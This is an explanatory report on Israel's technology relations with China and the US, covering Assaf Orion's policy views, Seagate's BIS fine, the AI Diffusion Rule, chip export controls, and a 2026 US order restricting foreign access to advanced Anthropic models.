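Jacob Nagel, a former Israeli national security adviser, and Mark Dubowitz, the head of FDD, want Israel to go further than Orion advises. In *Time for Israel to pivot away from Beijing*, they argue that Israel should keep its distance from China and that this would allow more cooperation with the United States. The Hudson Institute's *The China Factor in U.S.-Israel Relations* is more moderate and does not call for an end to all trade. But it complains that Israel had limited the screening committee's reach over high-tech to avoid offending China, and had antagonised American officials instead.

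Orion tells those who say Israel must choose between the United States and China that it chose the United States long ago. "Since when do people choose between their family and their grocer?" he asked in the Mosaic debate. In *No, Israel Isn't Falling Into China's Orbit*, Orion (2022) added that Israel's ties with China were already loosening.

Elliott Abrams, a veteran American diplomat, accepted much of this in the debate but asked why it had happened. He thought Israel had moved because the United States pushed it, and doubted that private pressure alone would have been enough. Orion conceded that American pressure was probably one catalyst, but objected to the tone of the public criticism, which he thought could turn American opinion against Israel. When Abrams raised the roughly one thousand Chinese students in Israel, Orion compared them with the 400,000 in the United States. The comparison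 helps gauge the scale of the problem, but a few students in a sensitive laboratory could still matter.

David Feith, a former State Department official, made an argument that is harder to reconcile with Orion's rule. Western export controls rely on checking that buyers will use products for civilian purposes. Feith said that China's policy of military-civil fusion defeats these checks because companies must share what they have with the armed forces. If he is right, few advanced technologies are safe to sell, and the "fields possible" are far fewer. Orion agreed that the old definitions of dual-use goods were out of date. He told the Atlantic Council that food, water, medical and climate technologies were still acceptable, but that other products needed more study. His list is plausible for irrigation equipment but less so for medicine. Fadlon and Ben Tzur note that the United States now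 reviews foreign investment in the life sciences because of possible military uses.

Other Israelis think the country already gives up too much. Carice Witte, founder of SIGNAL, an Israeli policy organisation that works on China, said in JNS's *Experts call on Israel to adopt 'more proactive role' in US-China conflict* that constant American demands had left Israel "completely reactive". She recommended following the example of Japan, which restricted chip-related trade with China quietly and on its own terms. Eiran describes another group who would accept limits on technology but want something from Washington in return.

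Orion's innovation alliance would partly meet that last demand by giving Israel research cooperation. He argued that Israel had less to lose than people assumed. In 2020 it exported about $170 million in services to China and about $17 billion to the United States. He accepted that supply chains less reliant on China would be slower and more expensive, but thought the added safety was worth it. He did not estimate what Israeli companies had lost by turning down Chinese customers and investors, so his figures cannot show whether the policy cost Israel little or had itself kept sales to China low.

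### Dependence on one president

By 2026 Orion was worried about Israel's relationship with the United States. In a July interview with Ron Ben-Yishai at a conference that ynet held with INSS, he said that Israel used to depend on American institutions broadly but now depended on the president personally. He said Trump had imposed ceasefires on Israel, dictated the terms of settlements, and informed it of the terms of his memorandum with Iran and his nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia. In Orion's view, Israel had lost some of its ability to shape its own future.

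Orion asked whether Israel's tie to Washington was a thread, dependent on a single person, or a rope, with support across the administration, the House and the Senate. A single person has a limited term and can change his agenda overnight, especially when he is unpredictable by design. Orion feared that Israel might be giving up the broader support.

He was talking about the alliance as a whole. But his warning also raises the question, which he did not ask in the interview, of whether Israel can still use a China rule that depends on knowing what Washington demands. The 2019 test assumed a settled American policy, which was reasonable while both parties supported the same approach and a published strategy set it out. A president who makes policy personally may demand something before his officials have worked out why, or drop a demand after a summit with Xi. Israel might then cancel a Chinese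 project to please Washington and find an American company doing similar business a year later. Refusing would also be risky, particularly if the president could respond by restricting Israel's access to weapons or AI chips.

The rule could still work if Israel gave more weight to the president's demands when Congress and the main departments support them, and relied more on its own assessment when they disagree. Orion's 2019 advice to talk regularly with many American agencies and make Israel's case in Congress would help Israel learn which demands have that support.

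## What do US controls on AI chips mean for Israel, and what has Orion said about them?

American controls on AI chips create two problems for Israel. Israeli companies may need American permission to sell products to China, even products they make in Israel. Israel also depends on American chips and AI models, which Washington can withhold. Orion has written a lot about Israeli technology reaching China, but he appears to have published nothing devoted to AI chip controls.

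### What Israeli companies may sell to China

AI developers train and run their models on processors that do huge numbers of calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls dual-use exports, restricted China's access to these chips. The controls also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the controls as a landmark in US-China relations.

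Such controls would be easy to avoid if they covered only goods leaving the United States, because Nvidia's processors come from factories in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule closes much of this gap. Ofer Granot and Daniel Rosenblatt explained it for Israeli readers in June 2023, in INSS's *Tightened Global Enforcement of US Export Controls*. BIS had by then issued ten versions, for different goods, countries and buyers. The one for Huawei, from August 2020, works like this:

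1. A company outside the United States makes a product, or part of one, using American software or technology that is under US export control.
2. The company wants to sell the product in a deal that involves Huawei.
3. It must first get a licence from BIS, even if it has no American owners and the goods never enter the United States.
4. If it sells without a licence, BIS can fine it or restrict its trade in American technology.

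Between August 2020 and September 2021, the hard drive maker Seagate sold Huawei 7.4 million drives without a licence, for about $1.1 billion. The drives were made outside the United States. Seagate's two competitors had stopped selling to Huawei, so it became Huawei's only supplier, and it lent Huawei the money to keep buying. In April 2023 two Seagate companies, one American and one Singaporean, agreed to pay $300 million, the largest civil fine BIS had ever imposed and more than double the net profit on the sales. Seagate also had to accept yearly inspections.

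An Israeli company could make the same mistake without breaking Israeli law. Suppose it builds storage equipment in Haifa with controlled American design software and sells it to Huawei. If the equipment is not on Israel's control list, the company needs no Israeli licence, but it still needs one from BIS. Israel's economy ministry asks licence applicants to declare in writing that no foreign country restricts the re-export of their goods, but this helps only if the company has a reason to apply.

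Granot and Rosenblatt treated the fine as a warning to Israeli firms, especially those hoping to fill the gap when competitors leave China. The comparison is imperfect, because Seagate had an American company that BIS could easily reach. A firm with no American assets might be harder to fine, but few Israeli technology firms could manage without American suppliers and customers. BIS had already sanctioned two Israeli spyware makers, NSO and Candiru. Granot and Rosenblatt wanted the Israeli government to warn exporters about the American rules and keep in touch with US officials, so that a company could quietly stop a bad sale before it became a case. They did not want Israel to copy the rules.

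The rules have since become harder to follow. In January 2026 BIS eased licensing for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, and a comparable AMD chip (Mayer Brown, *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) argued that China's rare earth controls had frightened Washington into a technology détente, and that the US might lose its long-term lead as a result.

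The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists in September 2025, then suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Once the suspension ends, an Israeli exporter that sells to a subsidiary of a restricted Chinese company may need a licence for sales that did not previously require one.

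### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until January 2025 Israelis had mostly worried about what they could sell. Then, a week before leaving office, President Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Eighteen close allies faced no limits, and China, Russia and other adversaries faced an almost complete ban. Israel was in the middle, with about 150 other countries. Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* set out the main terms for this tier:

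- A country could import about 50,000 advanced processors until 2027, or twice as many if it signed a security arrangement with Washington.
- Orders of up to about 1,700 processors needed no licence and did not count towards the limit.
- A company that won a special verified status could buy up to 320,000 processors over two years.
- Large American cloud companies could put no more than 7 percent of their computing capacity in any one of these countries.

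The defence ministry had opened an AI administration only weeks earlier. Elad Dvir, who headed its AI branch, told a Knesset committee that Israel was losing its security independence, and the ministry brought forward chip purchases planned for 2026. In CTech's *Israel's defense AI ambitions caught in the crossfire of U.S. chip policy*, a defence executive warned of delays to weapons the army urgently needed. Ariel Sobelman, a researcher at INSS, said that targeted killings might fail because commands would run too slowly. This seems exaggerated, because the rule limited new imports without taking away chips the army already had, and a military buyer could have placed orders below the licence threshold.

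Many of the civilian fears were overstated for the same reason. Israel was planning a national supercomputer with 1,000 processors, according to Globes, or 1,500, according to Sobelman. Israel could have bought either number in a single order without a licence. The limits on cloud companies were a more serious threat. Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* reported concern that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would build their data centres in unrestricted countries instead, and that Israeli founders would start their companies there.

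Globes attributed Israel's place in the middle tier to its failure to pass laws against technology leaking to China. The Americans had sought such laws since 2021, and the 2022 technology dialogue, which had a clause on export controls, was supposed to lead to them, but the Israeli government fell and its successor gave them little priority. This can't be the whole explanation, because Poland, Austria and Greece were in the same tier even though they apply the European Union's common export control rules.

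### The temptation of Chinese AI

A few days after the rule came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong AI model that it had apparently built cheaply and without the best chips. Israel's innovation ministry wrote that the country might now become a world leader in AI without massive investment. In an INSS paper, *The Temptation of Chinese AI*, Sobelman and Genkin (2025) argued that this was an illusion.

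DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of under $6 million covered only the final training run of another model, V3. It left out the data centres, the staff and the earlier work, which industry estimates put at about $500 million in total. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for the run, and outside estimates put its total stock at roughly 50,000 chips of that generation. Sobelman and Genkin concluded that Israel's planned supercomputer could not compete.

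Their own figures make the gap look smaller for the final training run. DeepSeek's took about 2.8 million processor-hours over 57 days, and 1,500 comparable chips could do the same work in roughly 78. But a laboratory also has to run many experiments to decide what to train, and Israel would have had only a small fraction of DeepSeek's chips for these, so the conclusion still holds, though for a somewhat different reason.

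Sobelman and Genkin warned that turning to Huawei chips or Chinese AI partners would be a serious mistake. They wanted Israel to get into the top tier and saw three ways to do it: an appeal to Trump, a wider Middle East settlement, or a revival of the 2022 dialogue. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu raised the matter with the commerce secretary in Washington that February, and said afterwards that the Americans planned to lift the restriction.

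In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule for anyone. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies, so Israel was one of many countries that had complained. Israel left the middle tier without fixing the laws that had supposedly put it there.

At the same time, BIS issued guidance that in effect barred anyone, American or not, from using or selling Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. Sobelman and Genkin had called turning to Chinese chips a strategic mistake in February, and by the summer it was also a legal risk.

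### Israel's access to chips in late 2026

Most Israeli buyers can probably import advanced American chips without a licence today, though this is an inference from several rules, not an official statement about Israel. On 19 November 2026, BIS removed the Diffusion Rule and restored its earlier licence requirements, which apply to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* explains that when BIS set those requirements in October 2023, it exempted any country that was also in one of two friendlier groups, A:5 and A:6. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* identifies those countries as Israel and Cyprus. Israel is therefore exempt if the restored requirements keep that exemption.

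The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sent there might be diverted. The rule does not name Israel, but the commerce secretary can add countries to the list.

The controls depend on a company's ownership as well as its location, so a laboratory with a Chinese parent company needs a licence for advanced chips even if it is in Israel. The November rule extends this principle to rented computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that selling access to a computer over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import.

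A data centre in Israel, or anywhere else, now needs a licence if it uses controlled chips to supply Chinese companies with computing power above 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. BIS also threatens import restrictions or a lower status under its controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

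On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the United Arab Emirates into group A:5, alongside long-standing NATO allies. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reported that this gave the Emirates and their state-run AI company, G42, almost unlimited access to American chips. It predicted that Israel would seek the same status. Israel may gain little access to chips from the change, since its exemption already appears to cover them, but A:5 status would also make it easier to buy other sensitive goods, including military items.

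The Emirati case also weakens the argument that Israel must show it is reliable on China to get American technology. The Emirates made no visible concessions on their ties with China, and G42 reportedly has links to Huawei. Just Security suggested that the Emirates' support in the Iran war mattered, and that business ties with Trump's family may have helped. Israel has its own channel through the Pax Silica partnership of January 2026, but the partnership does not by itself change the licence rules.

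### A sudden block on AI models

Israel needs access to American AI models as well as chips. Many Israeli companies build products on these models, which they reach over the internet. On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government acted because the models could find software weaknesses, which both attackers and defenders can use.

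The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' citizenship, so it shut the models down for everyone. *Export Controls for AI Models*, by the Israeli law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, warned that if access returned with conditions, Israeli companies might also have to keep some employees from using a model because of their citizenship. The law firm advised companies not to depend on a single AI supplier.

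The shutdown did not keep Anthropic's models off the market for good. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published tests of a successor, Fable 5.2, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The June order is still a warning, because Israel's standing as an ally did not protect its companies, and a favourable place in the chip rules would not have protected them either. BIS's November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the government had not needed that control in June.

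### What Orion has said about chips and AI

Orion has said little about these subjects, and mostly in general terms. AI or chips come up in his July 2019 list of coming challenges, in his July 2022 paper with Shira Efron on the technology dialogue, and in the June 2024 paper on China and Taiwan. None of these texts works out what American chip controls would mean for Israel.

Orion's most revealing comments came in a November 2022 podcast with the Atlantic Council, a month after BIS imposed its chip controls. He mentioned neither chips nor AI, but he did describe the problem behind the controls. He said military-civil fusion had spread the difficult area from weapons to dual-use goods and then to new technologies, and concluded that "the whole export control regimes are being challenged". He thought sorting technologies into red, yellow and green was too simple, and said Western governments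 were still looking for better definitions.

That account of why chips are hard to control is sound, since the same processor can recommend videos or help design a missile, but it leaves open where Israel should draw the line. In the podcast, Orion advised Israelis to do business with China while watching the American reaction in the rear-view mirror.

Judging by the publications on his INSS profile, Orion has since written mainly about other subjects. In his July 2026 interview with Ron Ben-Yishai, he dismissed the idea that Israel could become independent in weapons production. The argument applies at least as well to AI chips, which even the United States gets largely from Taiwan, but he did not make that connection.

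### Applying his rule to chips

Orion's 2019 test for American demands has three parts: a severe threat, a worked-out response and a clear request. He has not applied it in print to AI chips, so what follows is an inference from the test.

Israel clearly should comply with US controls on large supplies of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, because Washington has identified the military danger, written detailed rules and threatened countries that help to evade them. An Israeli data centre should therefore turn away a big Chinese customer unless it has an American licence. Under the rule, Israel should also stay away from Huawei's AI chips.

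The H200 is a harder case. Orion gave Israel more freedom where the United States sees little risk in its own dealings with China, and Washington now lets Nvidia seek licences for chips it used to withhold. An Israeli company with a less powerful product could fairly ask for the same treatment. But the policy might change again after an election or a summit, and Israel could then face complaints about a sale that was acceptable at the time. It is probably best for Israel to treat an American licence as sufficient, because adding its own ban would repeat the overcaution that followed the Harpy affair.

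The rule concerns how Israel should treat China, so it gives almost no guidance on Israel's own access to chips and models. Orion's proposed innovation alliance is more relevant, because it assumes that Washington will share more with an ally that contributes useful technology and protects it well. Sobelman made a similar case for finishing the 2022 dialogue. The Emirates got their upgrade by a quicker route, but according to Just Security, it might not survive a change of leadership in Washington.

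Orion's advice to talk to many American agencies is more practical here, because the Commerce Department issues the chip rules but does not always write them. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. An Israeli delegation that dealt only with the Commerce Department would have missed the people who drafted it.
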